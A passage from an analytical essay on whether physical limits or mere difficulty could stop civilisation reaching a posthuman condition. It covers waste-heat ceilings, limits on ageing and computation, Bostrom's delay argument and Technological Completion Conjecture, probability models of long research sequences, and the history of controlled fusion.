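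The true warming would probably be larger, because the formula holds the atmosphere fixed. For 1.2 watts of extra heat per square metre, it gives 0.36 kelvin, while the climate simulations Balbi and Lingam use as a check give 0.44 to 0.54. A trillion rich people would release about 20 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect about 3 kelvin of warming as a result. Scaling that up to 20 watts gives roughly 15 kelvin.

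Even so, the laws of nature would allow such a population, because people could cancel the heat by reflecting more sunlight. Raising the share of sunlight the Earth reflects from 30 to 36 per cent would offset 20 watts per square metre. People could also use solar power, since most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the planet anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels add new heat equal to only 30 per cent of the power they supply, which cuts the warming to about 1.8 kelvin. Panels with a more realistic efficiency of 20 per cent would have to cover five times the area, nearly a third of the planet, and the same reasoning gives more than 8 kelvin. However, the model overstates the heat that panels add, because clouds do most of the reflecting, and panels on the ground would not darken them.

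### Where waste heat puts the limit

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. Gurses uses a version of his scale, as do Balbi and Lingam, in which a civilisation using *P* watts has the index *K* = (log<sub>10</sub> *P* − 6)/10. Humanity uses 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, which gives it an index of 0.73. An index of 1 corresponds to 10<sup>16</sup> watts, the power a trillion rich people would use at 10,000 watts each.

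Balbi and Lingam set the ceiling too low when they calculate that no civilisation on an Earth-like planet could go beyond an index of about 0.85 to 0.9 without making the planet uninhabitable. Their limit would rule out a trillion people living on Earth at 10 kilowatts each. An index of 0.9 means 10<sup>15</sup> watts, and by their own warming law, that much heat would raise the surface temperature by only about 0.6 kelvin. Their formula for the ceiling multiplies the planet's surface area by the difference between the strongest and the weakest starlight under which it could keep liquid water. With starlight in watts per square metre, the formula gives an index of about 1.17 for a star like the Sun, or some 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. They seem to have entered the starlight as a fraction of what the Earth receives. The corrected ceiling is generous, since it assumes a planet that starts out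 as cold as a habitable planet can be. For the Earth at its present temperature, a warming of 42 kelvin corresponds to an index of 1.09.

The slip does not affect their main result, which is about growth. Energy use that grows by 1 per cent a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. The starting level hardly matters, because growth at that rate makes up a tenfold difference in about 230 years. From its present level, world energy use would reach 10<sup>16</sup> watts in about 630 years at 1 per cent a year, and in half that time at 2 per cent.

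Dutil and Dumas set the limit much lower, at one watt of waste heat per square metre, though they call the choice arbitrary. They equate this with 127 terawatts, but that figure uses only the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. Over the Earth's whole surface, the limit is about 510 terawatts, or 510 watts each for a trillion people. They conclude that a civilisation must stop growing after a few hundred years at most.

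Technology can keep advancing after energy use stops growing. World energy use has risen about sixfold since 1950, while Gurses calculates that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion over the same period. The argument that waste heat will make technology plateau therefore works only if new capabilities need ever more power, which is false for most of the posthuman criteria.

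### A trillion people elsewhere

The limits on waste heat also apply only to one planet. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre into empty space, so a person who uses 10 kilowatts needs about 22 square metres of radiator. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, 37 square metres of solar panels with 20 per cent efficiency would supply that power. The Sun emits about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, some 40 billion times what a trillion rich people would use at 10 kilowatts each. Materials are also plentiful. If each of those trillion people needed 1,000 tonnes of structure and radiation shielding, the total would be about a thousandth of the mass of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt.

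Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, relate the energy that a spreading civilisation could draw from starlight to the radius *R* of the region whose resources it can use. Their fitted line, the luminosity limit, allows about 10<sup>13.4</sup> × *R*<sup>1.5</sup> joules a year, with *R* in metres. No civilisation could quite reach this limit, because some useful energy is always lost as waste heat. A trillion rich people would use about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules a year, just under the 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> allowed for a region the size of the Earth. For a region that reaches from the Sun to the Earth's orbit, the limit is more than four million times what they would need.

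The line is rough. It runs through Kardashev's conventional levels, and at the size of the Earth it gives less than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the planet. A civilisation could also exceed it by using the mass of stars instead of their light, and that mass would then set the next limit. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole can release between 6 and 32 per cent, by Gurses's figures.

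In earlier work, Haqq-Misra's group constructed ten scenarios for humanity 1,000 years from now, and all ten fall below the luminosity limit. Nine of them use less energy than a trillion rich people would. The "Transhumanism" scenario uses only about five times as much energy as the world does today, even though its people draw on resources as far out as the Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune. The scenarios are imagined rather than forecast, but the group checked them for consistency, and they suggest that a civilisation could change radically without using vast amounts of energy.

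Nobody knows whether people could stay healthy and raise children away from the Earth. Weightlessness harms the body, although a rotating habitat could replace weight with centrifugal force. Such problems might be very hard to solve, but no known law of physics makes them impossible to solve.

### Five hundred years of life

People would have a life expectancy of 500 years, without being immortal, if their risk of death stayed at 0.2 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is a constant *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is about e<sup>−*ht*</sup>, and summing this over all future years gives a life expectancy of 1/*h*. At 0.2 per cent, half would die before the age of 350, and about one in seven would live past 1,000. In rich countries, accidents and violence kill fewer than one person in a thousand each year, so they would not by themselves keep life expectancy below 500 years.

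Ageing limits human lifespan by doubling an adult's yearly risk of death about every eight years. According to most theories, ageing results from weak natural selection. A gene that helps the young may harm the old, and selection does little to remove harm that comes after reproduction has begun. *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging* (Nelson and Masel, 2017) points out that these theories leave open the possibility of delaying ageing indefinitely by finding and changing the genes responsible.

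Nelson and Masel argue that competition between cells within one body poses a deeper obstacle. Some cells lose vigour over time. Competition allows healthier cells to replace them, but it also favours cells that multiply at the expense of their neighbours, as cancer cells do. Suppressing competition restrains these cancer-like cells but leaves the sluggish ones in place. On this account, a multicellular body must decline in one of these ways or both.

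Other biologists doubt that ageing is inevitable. *Horizons in the evolution of aging*, a review of the field, describes it as "apparently neither inevitable nor universal", because germ lines and several organisms show no such decline. Germ lines, the cell lineages that pass from parents to offspring, are a weak counterexample because selection between whole organisms removes the defective ones. Multicellular animals that do not age are a stronger counterexample to Nelson and Masel's argument. The usual example is the hydra, a small freshwater polyp, though it renews almost its entire body from stem cells, which humans cannot do.

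Wordsworth and Shanley (2023) raise a different challenge in *A novel theory of ageing independent of damage accumulation*. They cite experiments in which old tissue became more youthful after researchers joined the circulation of an old animal to that of a young one, or switched on the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can return adult cells to an embryonic state. In their view, such results show that tissue can regain youthfulness without using much energy and despite extensive damage. If so, part of the loss of vigour in Nelson and Masel's argument may be reversible, but the risk that competition will favour cancer remains.

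Even if Nelson and Masel are right that ageing cannot be stopped, the criterion depends on how fast it proceeds. Mathematical models that include the same conflict between cells still allow ageing to be slowed. *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer* finds that an intermediate level of competition best delays ageing.

In the 2022 model from *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition*, an organism lives longer and develops cancer later when its cells alternate between competing and cooperating, but it can still only postpone ageing.

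For people to have a remaining life expectancy of about 500 years, ageing would have to become about fifty times slower, but it would not have to stop. Someone who starts with a yearly risk of death of 0.1 per cent would have that life expectancy if the risk doubled every 420 years instead of every eight. Slowing ageing this much is far beyond anything medicine can do.

The argument also concerns a body that depends on its own cells for renewal. *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing* describes how systems of interdependent parts tend to age and collapse, and how renewal counters this but lets in harmful mutations when it happens by cell division. Doctors could in principle grow replacement cells or organs outside the body, test them, and discard the faulty ones, much as selection between organisms removes harmful mutations from germ lines. The brain is the hardest case,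 because replacing much of it at once might destroy the person being treated. That is a reason to expect great difficulty, but Nelson and Masel's argument does not show that gradual repair from outside is impossible.

### Minds and senses

The posthuman threshold for cognition is two standard deviations above the present human maximum. If ability followed a normal distribution, the most able of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold would be more than 8 above it. No one knows how to measure ability at that level, but physics can still show whether a brain already does as much computation as its energy allows.

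The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Before the erasure, the bit may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state, so its entropy falls by *k*<sub>B</sub> ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which requires releasing at least Landauer's minimum heat into them. Bérut and colleagues tested this with a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two wells. Gurses reports that the heat came close to Landauer's minimum as they moved the bead more slowly.

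At body temperature, Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. If each operation erased 64 bits, the minimum power would be 0.2 milliwatts, a hundred-thousandth of what the brain uses. A device that ran fast and almost never made an error would need more. Gurses's benchmark for reliable switching is about a hundred times Landauer's minimum, and 20 watts would then still support about a thousand times the brain's estimated rate. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, 20 watts would support about a hundred times that rate.

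Landauer's limit applies to erasing information rather than to computing as such. Charles Bennett later showed that a computer can in principle avoid erasure by keeping every step reversible, so its logic would require no minimum amount of energy. Such a computer would run more slowly and need more parts.

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast any machine can compute, even a reversible one. A system with energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. It can make at most 2*E*/π*ħ* such changes a second. The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this bound to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter occupying one litre. If all the energy equivalent of its mass (*mc*²) went into computation, the laptop could perform about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, 35 orders of magnitude above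 the estimate for the brain.

Nobody could use Lloyd's laptop in practice, because it would have a temperature of about 600 million kelvin and would have to radiate about as much power as the Sun to get rid of its errors. Lloyd also considered compressing its kilogram of matter into a black hole, which would evaporate in about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds. The calculation sets an upper bound but does not establish how close a real machine could come to it. It does show that neither energy nor the speed of physical change puts a ceiling anywhere near the human level.

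More operations would not necessarily produce more intelligence, since a faster computer does not correct a bad program. Biology provides better evidence that physical law permits intelligence above the human level. The most able people have brains of ordinary size that use an ordinary amount of energy, and human brains evolved under the constraints of passing through the birth canal and surviving when food was scarce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a brain that evolved under these constraints had reached the limit of what any physical system could do.

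Control over sensory input, the fourth criterion, requires even less energy. If a person's senses together carry 10<sup>8</sup> bits a second, which is a generous estimate, existing optical links could deliver that stream using about 5 milliwatts. Computing a convincing world would take more energy, but the world would need only as much detail as the senses can take in. The hard part is connecting the signal to the nerves for touch, smell and balance, which is a problem of engineering and surgery.

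Psychological suffering, which the fifth criterion requires to be rare, depends on the state of the brain. Some people already go for long periods with very little of it, so the necessary brain states are physically possible. A posthuman condition would require almost everyone to be in such states almost all the time, and no law of physics prevents states that are possible in one brain from occurring in ten billion.

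### The margin between present use and the limits

Each limit discussed so far is real, but it explains a plateau only if it lies below the posthuman threshold. Gurses proposes a capability scale that is useful here because it combines two kinds of limit. It adds to Kardashev's index *K* a second index, *B*, for the energy a civilisation uses in each operation that sets a bit of matter to a chosen value. The idea comes from the cosmologist John Barrow, who ranked civilisations by the smallest things they could manipulate. Gurses sets *B* to zero at Landauer's minimum for the temperature of empty space, 2.7 kelvin. A difference of 0.1 on either index means a tenfold difference in the quantity it measures.

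Humanity's logic circuits are at *B* = −0.78, so they use nearly eight orders of magnitude more energy than this minimum. Two of those orders come from releasing heat at room temperature instead of at the temperature of space, and eliminating that loss entirely would take an infinitely large radiator. The remaining 5.7 come from the devices and their power supply. Raising humanity's power to 10<sup>16</sup> watts would multiply the number of operations by about 500, whereas bringing its circuits down to Landauer's minimum at room temperature would multiply it by about 500,000. A civilisation that never used more power than today's could therefore still perform far more computation.

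Gurses also derives a ceiling on the number of irreversible operations a civilisation could ever perform. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a civilisation can only ever reach a finite region, which can absorb only a finite amount of entropy. This limits the total to about 5 × 10<sup>122</sup> operations. A trillion minds that each erased bits at the rate assumed above for the brain would take more than 10<sup>86</sup> years to reach that limit. The ceiling is therefore far too high to explain why a civilisation would stop before it became posthuman.

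On Earth the margins are much smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate them to judge whether energy or land would soon stop growth in an economy where AI did most of the work. They conclude that energy use could grow by about three orders of magnitude and built-up land by about two. Their energy figure looks low. They assume that 4.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts of sunlight reach the Earth and that the world uses 4 × 10<sup>13</sup>, but Gurses's figures for sunlight and energy use give a ratio of about 6,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude. Waste heat reduces this margin. If people did nothing to offset it, they would reach the lower of Balbi and Lingam's thresholds at about 550 times present energy use.

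Land is the tighter limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, so built-up land could grow 67-fold. A trillion people would be about 120 times the present population. Covering all habitable land with towns as dense as today's would house only about 550 billion people. Housing a trillion would require 10,000 people per square kilometre, which is nearly twice the density of today's towns and about half that of Paris. Such a world would have little room for farms or wilderness, and few people would choose it, but physics does not rule it out.

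These margins bear mainly on whether a posthuman condition could exist. The second half of P2, about developing the technologies for it, needs separate support. The criteria provide some, since most of them require more of something that already exists: a large population, lifespans of decades, the ability to think, and partial control over what people see and hear. None of the thresholds requires conditions that only the early universe could provide, or more energy or matter than the solar system contains. A law that blocked development would have to take effect between the present values and the thresholds, and nobody has proposed a law that does so for all of them. All the routes to the thresholds could still be too difficult for people to follow, even if no law blocks them.

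### Laws that nobody has discovered

All these comparisons use physics as known in 2026, and limits of this kind have moved before. Gurses gives examples of limits rising and falling. Physicists once thought that stars shone by slowly contracting, until the discovery of fusion raised estimates of the energy available to a star by a factor of more than a hundred. Freeman Dyson calculated in 1979 that life in an ever-expanding universe could process an unlimited amount of information with a finite supply of energy. Astronomers then discovered that the expansion is accelerating, and Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that life could process only a finite amount of information.

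A discovery that raised a ceiling would not affect the premise, which requires only that the ceiling be above the threshold. For example, Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention speculative proposals to extract energy from the quantum vacuum. If one of these worked, it would supply vastly more power than starlight, but a trillion people would not need the extra power.

Natural law could explain a plateau only if a new discovery lowered the ceilings a long way. Even the change from Dyson's infinite total to a finite one left about 10<sup>122</sup> operations. New physics also has to agree with the experiments that confirmed the old, so it usually matters most where nobody has tested the old theory, at very high energies, at very small distances or in very strong gravity. Lloyd's laptop would operate under such conditions, but long lives, better brains and solar-powered habitats involve ordinary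 matter at ordinary temperatures, where physicists have tested the laws most thoroughly.

A new principle about complex systems would threaten the premise more than a new particle or force would. Nelson and Masel's argument is of this type, since it relies on how selection works among cells and not on any special physics. Someone might one day prove something similar about minds, for instance that beyond a certain level every gain in intelligence brings a matching loss of stability. Such a principle would be compatible with every experiment in fundamental physics, so the margins in energy and computation are no evidence against it. But it would rule out only one of the criteria for a posthuman condition, or perhaps two. To rule out the condition altogether, a principle would also have to keep the population below a trillion, which a limit on intelligence would not do.

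## When difficulty means delay and when it means never

No known law of nature keeps people below the posthuman level, but every way of reaching it might still be too difficult. Bostrom replies that ordinary difficulty cannot cause a plateau. Many hard steps would take a long time, he argues, but humanity could apparently complete them as long as each one is feasible. He sets timescales aside here, so a delay of ten thousand years would not count against his argument.

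Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- A finite number of steps leads from here to a posthuman condition.
- Each step is individually feasible.
- People keep working until they have taken the last one.
- Civilisation lasts long enough for them to do so.

Bostrom states the second and fourth more or less openly. The first is easy to overlook, because improvement can continue forever without reaching a given threshold. Suppose life expectancy starts at 70 and rises by 10 years in the first century, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third, and so on. The gains add up to only 20 years, so life expectancy never passes 90, let alone 500. For practical purposes, a civilisation in this position has plateaued, even though it never runs out of feasible steps.

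Bostrom discusses the premise of continued work separately, where he considers a decision to stop. But work on one technology can also lapse while other research flourishes, because the people who might have done it find other problems more interesting or better paid.

### Three readings of "feasible"

If "feasible" means achievable with the knowledge and tools people already have, the second premise is false for nearly every route. For example, nobody today could slow human ageing fiftyfold. If every step were feasible in this sense, reaching a posthuman condition would require construction but no further research.

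A step might instead be feasible once people have taken the steps before it. Nobody in 1926 could have built a Moon rocket, but Goddard could fly a small liquid-fuelled one, and that flight helped to make larger ones feasible. Bostrom's argument needs at least this reading, but nobody can inspect the later steps in advance, so the claim that all of them are feasible is a prediction. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that theoretical applied science might study possible pathways to a technology as well as finished designs, and so help with "the bootstrap problem of how to get from here to there". The assembler dispute shows how hard it is to study pathways on paper.

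The third reading adds that the step must come at a bearable cost. Without this condition, the premise can be true but useless. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, assumes that people will realise any technology physics does not prohibit, "provided that sufficient resources are invested". No shortage of money or material could count against that assumption, because any failure can be attributed to insufficient resources. Takahashi also makes a more substantive assumption, that someone will realise those technologies whose expected benefits justify the investment. This covers motive as well as means, but only for technologies that look worth the investment beforehand. Takahashi adopts both assumptions without defending them, to concentrate on other questions.

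A civilisation may be able to manage each step in a long sequence but not all of them together. If each generation pays for its own step out of its own income, the number of steps does not matter. It does matter when the steps use up a stock that does not renew itself. If each of fifty steps used up 3 per cent of the world's helium, there would be enough for only the first thirty-three. And if each advance costs more than the last, a civilisation's means have to grow as well.

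Below, a step is individually feasible if it satisfies both the second and third readings, meaning that people can take it at a bearable cost once they have taken the steps before it.

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

According to the delay argument, humanity could reach a posthuman condition. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is the stronger and broader claim that, if research continues, people will obtain every important basic capability that possible technology could provide.

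Bostrom pictures the space of technological capabilities as a large box of finite volume, and research effort as sand. Where people pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. He says researchers could eventually reach even a capability that nobody has prioritized, either by coming upon it indirectly or because general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

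I think the picture is fine as an illustration, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that sand can reach every part of the box, whereas some capabilities might lie behind walls. The second is that the box is small compared with the supply of sand.

Whether the conjecture is plausible depends on its wording. The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* extends it to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That version is almost certainly false. No physical law forbids searching for the key to the 1,000-digit lock, but no civilisation could finish the search. Bostrom's own version avoids this counterexample because it is limited to important basic capabilities and to technologies consistent with material constraints. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) states it more loosely, saying that unless civilisation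 collapses, people will eventually develop all possible technologies that are generally useful.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might stay out of reach however long people work on it, in which case the premise about feasible steps fails. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues. In that case the premise about continued work fails, at least for that technology.

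The second kind of failure has happened before, but only temporarily. The Chinese used small paper lanterns lifted by hot air many centuries before 1783, when a balloon first carried people. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made wheeled figurines, but their societies did not use wheels for transport. They lacked draught animals, though handcarts and wheelbarrows need none. Wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico from another continent, but a civilisation that covers the whole planet has no outsiders to bring it what it has missed.

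Clancy, an economist who writes about research on innovation, gives reasons why such gaps might last. Technologies are partly combinations of earlier ones, so the number of possibilities is enormous, and people explore them haphazardly. A few options get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract most of the later investment. To illustrate the number of possibilities, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose ten components from a thousand, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than eight billion years.

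Clancy also gives reasons why this may not matter much. The useful part of the space may be small even if the whole is vast. Researchers can probably discover the same few regularities of nature by many paths. And inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead and discard most combinations without building them. These reasons are strongest for capabilities that many people want and can describe in advance, such as cheap energy or a cure for cancer, and weaker for capabilities nobody has thought of.

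The argument about a plateau does not require the full conjecture. If dozens of important capabilities stayed undeveloped for ever, the conjecture would be false, but a single completed route would still produce a posthuman condition. Bostrom does need something close to the full conjecture in the 2014 talk, where he uses it as a background assumption in reasoning about dangerous technologies. If people will eventually develop both molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence, they will have to face the dangers of both and can choose only the order. That reasoning fails if a civilisation can leave a feasible technology undeveloped indefinitely.

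### How long fifty steps take

A simple model shows what the delay argument gets right. Suppose that once people are ready for a step, they have the same chance of completing it in every year that follows. The wait then has what mathematicians call an exponential distribution. If the average wait for step *i* is *m<sub>i</sub>* years, the average for the whole sequence is the sum:

E(*T*) = *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + … + *m<sub>n</sub>*

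If there are finitely many steps and each has a finite average wait, the expected total delay is the sum of those averages, which is also finite. People who keep trying will therefore eventually finish with probability 1. The averages add up this way whether or not the waits are exponentially distributed, and even if one slow step tends to be followed by another.

Take 50 steps, of which the first takes 10 years on average and each takes 10 per cent longer than the one before. The total is

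10 × (1.1<sup>50</sup> − 1)/0.1 ≈ 11,600 years.

The last step takes about 1,070 years on average, and the last seven steps take roughly half the total time. The finishing date has a standard deviation of about 2,600 years. During the later steps, thirty generations might pass without an important advance, but by Bostrom's standard this is still only a delay.

A finite wait can also be far too long. If the same pattern continued for 170 steps, the expected total would be more than a billion years, which is roughly the longest the Earth is likely to stay habitable. With 500 steps, it would be about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. Both sequences satisfy the first premise, and every step has a finite average wait, but the premise that civilisation lasts long enough fails.

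Even 11,600 years is a long time to survive. Suppose that in each year there is a chance *r* that the enterprise ends for good, through extinction, an irreversible collapse or anything else that stops research permanently. During any one step, success and the final end are in a race. Success comes along at a rate of 1/*m<sub>i</sub>* a year and the end at a rate of *r*, so success comes first with probability 1/(1 + *rm<sub>i</sub>*). To finish, people must win every race:

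P(finish) = 1/[(1 + *rm*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + *rm*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 + *rm<sub>n</sub>*)]

With the yearly risk *r* at 1 in 10,000, the first step has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and even the last has a 90 per cent chance. Multiplying the chances for all 50 steps gives a 32 per cent chance of finishing. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finishing would be about 1 in 12,000. A 90 per cent chance would require reducing the yearly risk to about 1 in 110,000.

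So a long delay can be fatal even if no single step is especially hard. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom calls the human condition "a kind of metastable region", which a civilisation can leave through either extinction or technological maturity. The delay argument shows that maturity remains reachable, but not that a civilisation will reach it before going extinct.

Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic. Bostrom mentions reasons to think the danger will fall steeply after a critical period of perhaps a few centuries. Self-sustaining space colonies would protect humanity against disasters on any one planet, and a superintelligence could plan for humanity's survival. But superintelligence is one of the technologies that a long delay would postpone, so anyone who expects very slow progress cannot count on it for protection in the meantime. Space colonies are a better candidate, since people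 might settle other worlds while still living recognisably human lives.

The model also assumes that a completed step stays completed, but knowledge is sometimes lost. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy replaced lemon juice with lime juice that contained much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions whose doctors no longer understood what had prevented it. Widespread copying makes such losses less likely now. A global collapse could still undo several steps, which would lengthen both the delay and people's exposure to the risk of a final end.

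### Trying for ever and failing

The model gives people the same chance of success each year. If the chance falls with every failure, endless effort may not be enough.

Suppose the chance of success is 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The probability that every try fails is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) …

Each factor has the form (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/*k*², so most of the terms cancel. After *n* tries the product is (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 2), which is 3/4 after one try, 0.55 after nine and 0.505 after ninety-nine, and it approaches one half. Someone who keeps trying forever, with some chance of success on every try, therefore has a 50% chance of never succeeding.

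If the chances of success on successive tries are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, success is certain in the end, even though the chance on each try falls towards zero. The probability that the first *n* tries all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

The difference depends on whether the chances of success add up to a finite number. The series 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to about 0.645, whereas 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. A try that succeeds with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*, which is at most e<sup>−*p*</sup>, so the probability that every try fails is at most e raised to minus the sum of the chances. Permanent failure therefore has probability zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, that probability is above zero unless some try is certain to work.

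Bostrom makes the same exception to his claim about recurrent collapse, for cases where the chance of a breakout "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate". The two series show what "sufficiently rapid" means. His discussion of technological difficulty, earlier in the same paper, needs the exception just as much but doesn't include it. A step whose chance of success keeps falling is feasible in the sense that people might take it at any time, but they may still never take it.

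Even when eventual success is certain, the average wait can be infinite. Suppose the chance of success is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. One project in a hundred will still be unsuccessful after 99 tries, and one in a thousand after 999. These long waits are rare, but they are long enough to make the average infinite. The delay argument must therefore assume more than eventual success to estimate the delay.

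The chance of success can fall over time because researchers usually try the most promising approach first and, if it fails, are left with less promising ones. Failure also drives away money and talent, so attempts become less frequent. But a failed experiment often teaches people what to try next, and progress in neighbouring fields supplies better tools even when nobody is working on the problem. Bostrom illustrates this spillover with a box in which sand that piles up in one place spills into the next. If learning and spillover are strong enough, the chance of success rises with time, and a series of failures only delays it.

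### Controlled fusion since the 1950s

Controlled fusion is a good historical test because physicists have pursued it for more than seventy years without building a power station. Fusion power would not by itself create a posthuman condition, but it poses the same kind of problem. Fusion is physically possible, since it powers the Sun and the United States set off the first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952. The difficulty is releasing the energy gradually, in a machine that can survive it.

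The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees, dense enough, and able to hold its heat for long enough. Multiplying its density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat gives the triple product, a rough measure of how close a machine is to producing more energy than it takes in.

Early forecasts for fusion were optimistic. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958, British researchers announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion by heating its fuel. Within months they found that the neutrons they had taken as evidence came from another process.

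Better results came in 1968, when Soviet physicists reported unusually hot fuel in a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that confines the fuel with magnetic fields. The next year, a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the measurements. Over the following three decades, researchers raised the triple product by a factor of roughly ten thousand. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

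Progress with magnets then slowed, and the next milestone came from lasers. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California achieved ignition when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule that released 3.15 megajoules. In 2025 the facility obtained 8.6 megajoules from about 2.1. These figures exclude the electricity used to run the lasers, which is about 300 megajoules per shot. A power station would also have to repeat the shot several times a second.

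As of 2026, no fusion machine supplies electricity to a grid. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, should produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into its plasma, but under the schedule announced in 2024 it will not begin research until 2034 or use deuterium and tritium until 2039. Several private companies promise results much sooner. Engineers also have to find materials that can withstand years of neutron bombardment and secure a supply of tritium, which decays with a half-life of about twelve years. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than the world's civilian stock. Plants will therefore have to make their own from lithium, and nobody has demonstrated the complete cycle.

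*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on extraterrestrial civilisations, argues that technology will eventually meet a fundamental limit, but still says that controlled fusion power should be possible in the relatively near future.

The history of fusion research fits the delay argument in one respect, since the problem divided into steps and researchers completed many of them, often after a long wait. It also shows that the number of years a problem takes is a poor measure of its difficulty. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration drew up five plans for magnetic fusion with different levels of funding. The fastest aimed for a demonstration reactor by about 1990. The planners warned that the slowest might never produce a practical fusion power system. American spending on magnetic fusion then fell by well over half, after inflation, between the early 1980s and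 the late 1990s. Some of the delay therefore came from funding choices, though nobody can now say how much.

Fusion cannot confirm the argument, however, because researchers have not yet reached the goal. Fusion stations might also work but never be profitable. If solar panels and batteries stay cheaper, companies may have no reason to build fusion stations, and a feasible technology would go unused. That would hardly be a counterexample to the Technological Completion Conjecture, which concerns basic capabilities rather than the machines that provide them, because people would have abundant energy either way.

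### What an observer in the middle of a delay can know

Suppose someone during a long delay thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next step is impossible, and that otherwise it will take an average of 50 more years. Each year without success is some evidence that the step is impossible, and the strength of that evidence depends on how sure the person is of the 50-year average. The table gives the probability that the step will never happen, first for someone certain of the average and then for someone who regards it as a rough guess.

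| Years without success | Average wait known to be 50 years | Average wait uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 23% | 18% |
| 100 | 45% | 25% |
| 200 | 86% | 36% |
| 500 | more than 99.9% | 55% |

In the last column, the chance that a feasible step is still incomplete after *t* years is 50/(50 + *t*). This assumes an observer who spreads belief over many possible rates of success, with an average of one per 50 years. As the wait grows, the observer mostly learns that the step is slower than expected, and only secondarily that it may be impossible. This is a sensible way to reason about fusion. If Bhabha's two decades had been the true average wait, the chance of still waiting for a power station after 71 years would be about 3 per cent. His timescale was therefore probably wrong, but the long wait is much weaker evidence that a power station cannot be built.

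The same uncertainty makes the estimated remaining wait grow as a delay continues. For the observer in the last column, a feasible step that has already taken 70 years has a median remaining wait of 120 years, and after 200 years the median is 250. Someone who knew the true rate would expect the same remaining wait no matter how long the delay had lasted.

General slowdowns are no easier to interpret. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* points to the slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, and to slower growth in the power of the world's fastest supercomputers, but allows that the slowdown may be temporary. Someone on the fortieth step of the 50-step sequence would see something similar, since that step takes about 410 years on average, compared with 10 for the first. They would be about 7,600 years from the end. Someone on the fortieth step of a 170-step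 sequence would have the same history to go by, but would be more than a billion years from the end.

Knowing what physics allows helps only a little in predicting when it will happen. Bostrom remarks in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to, not when. He expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its physical limit around 2007, but noted that Moore's law had already survived several changes of technology. Chipmakers did change the materials in their transistors at about that time, and kept improving their chips. The limits of an existing method are often easier to calculate than the prospects of one that nobody has invented.

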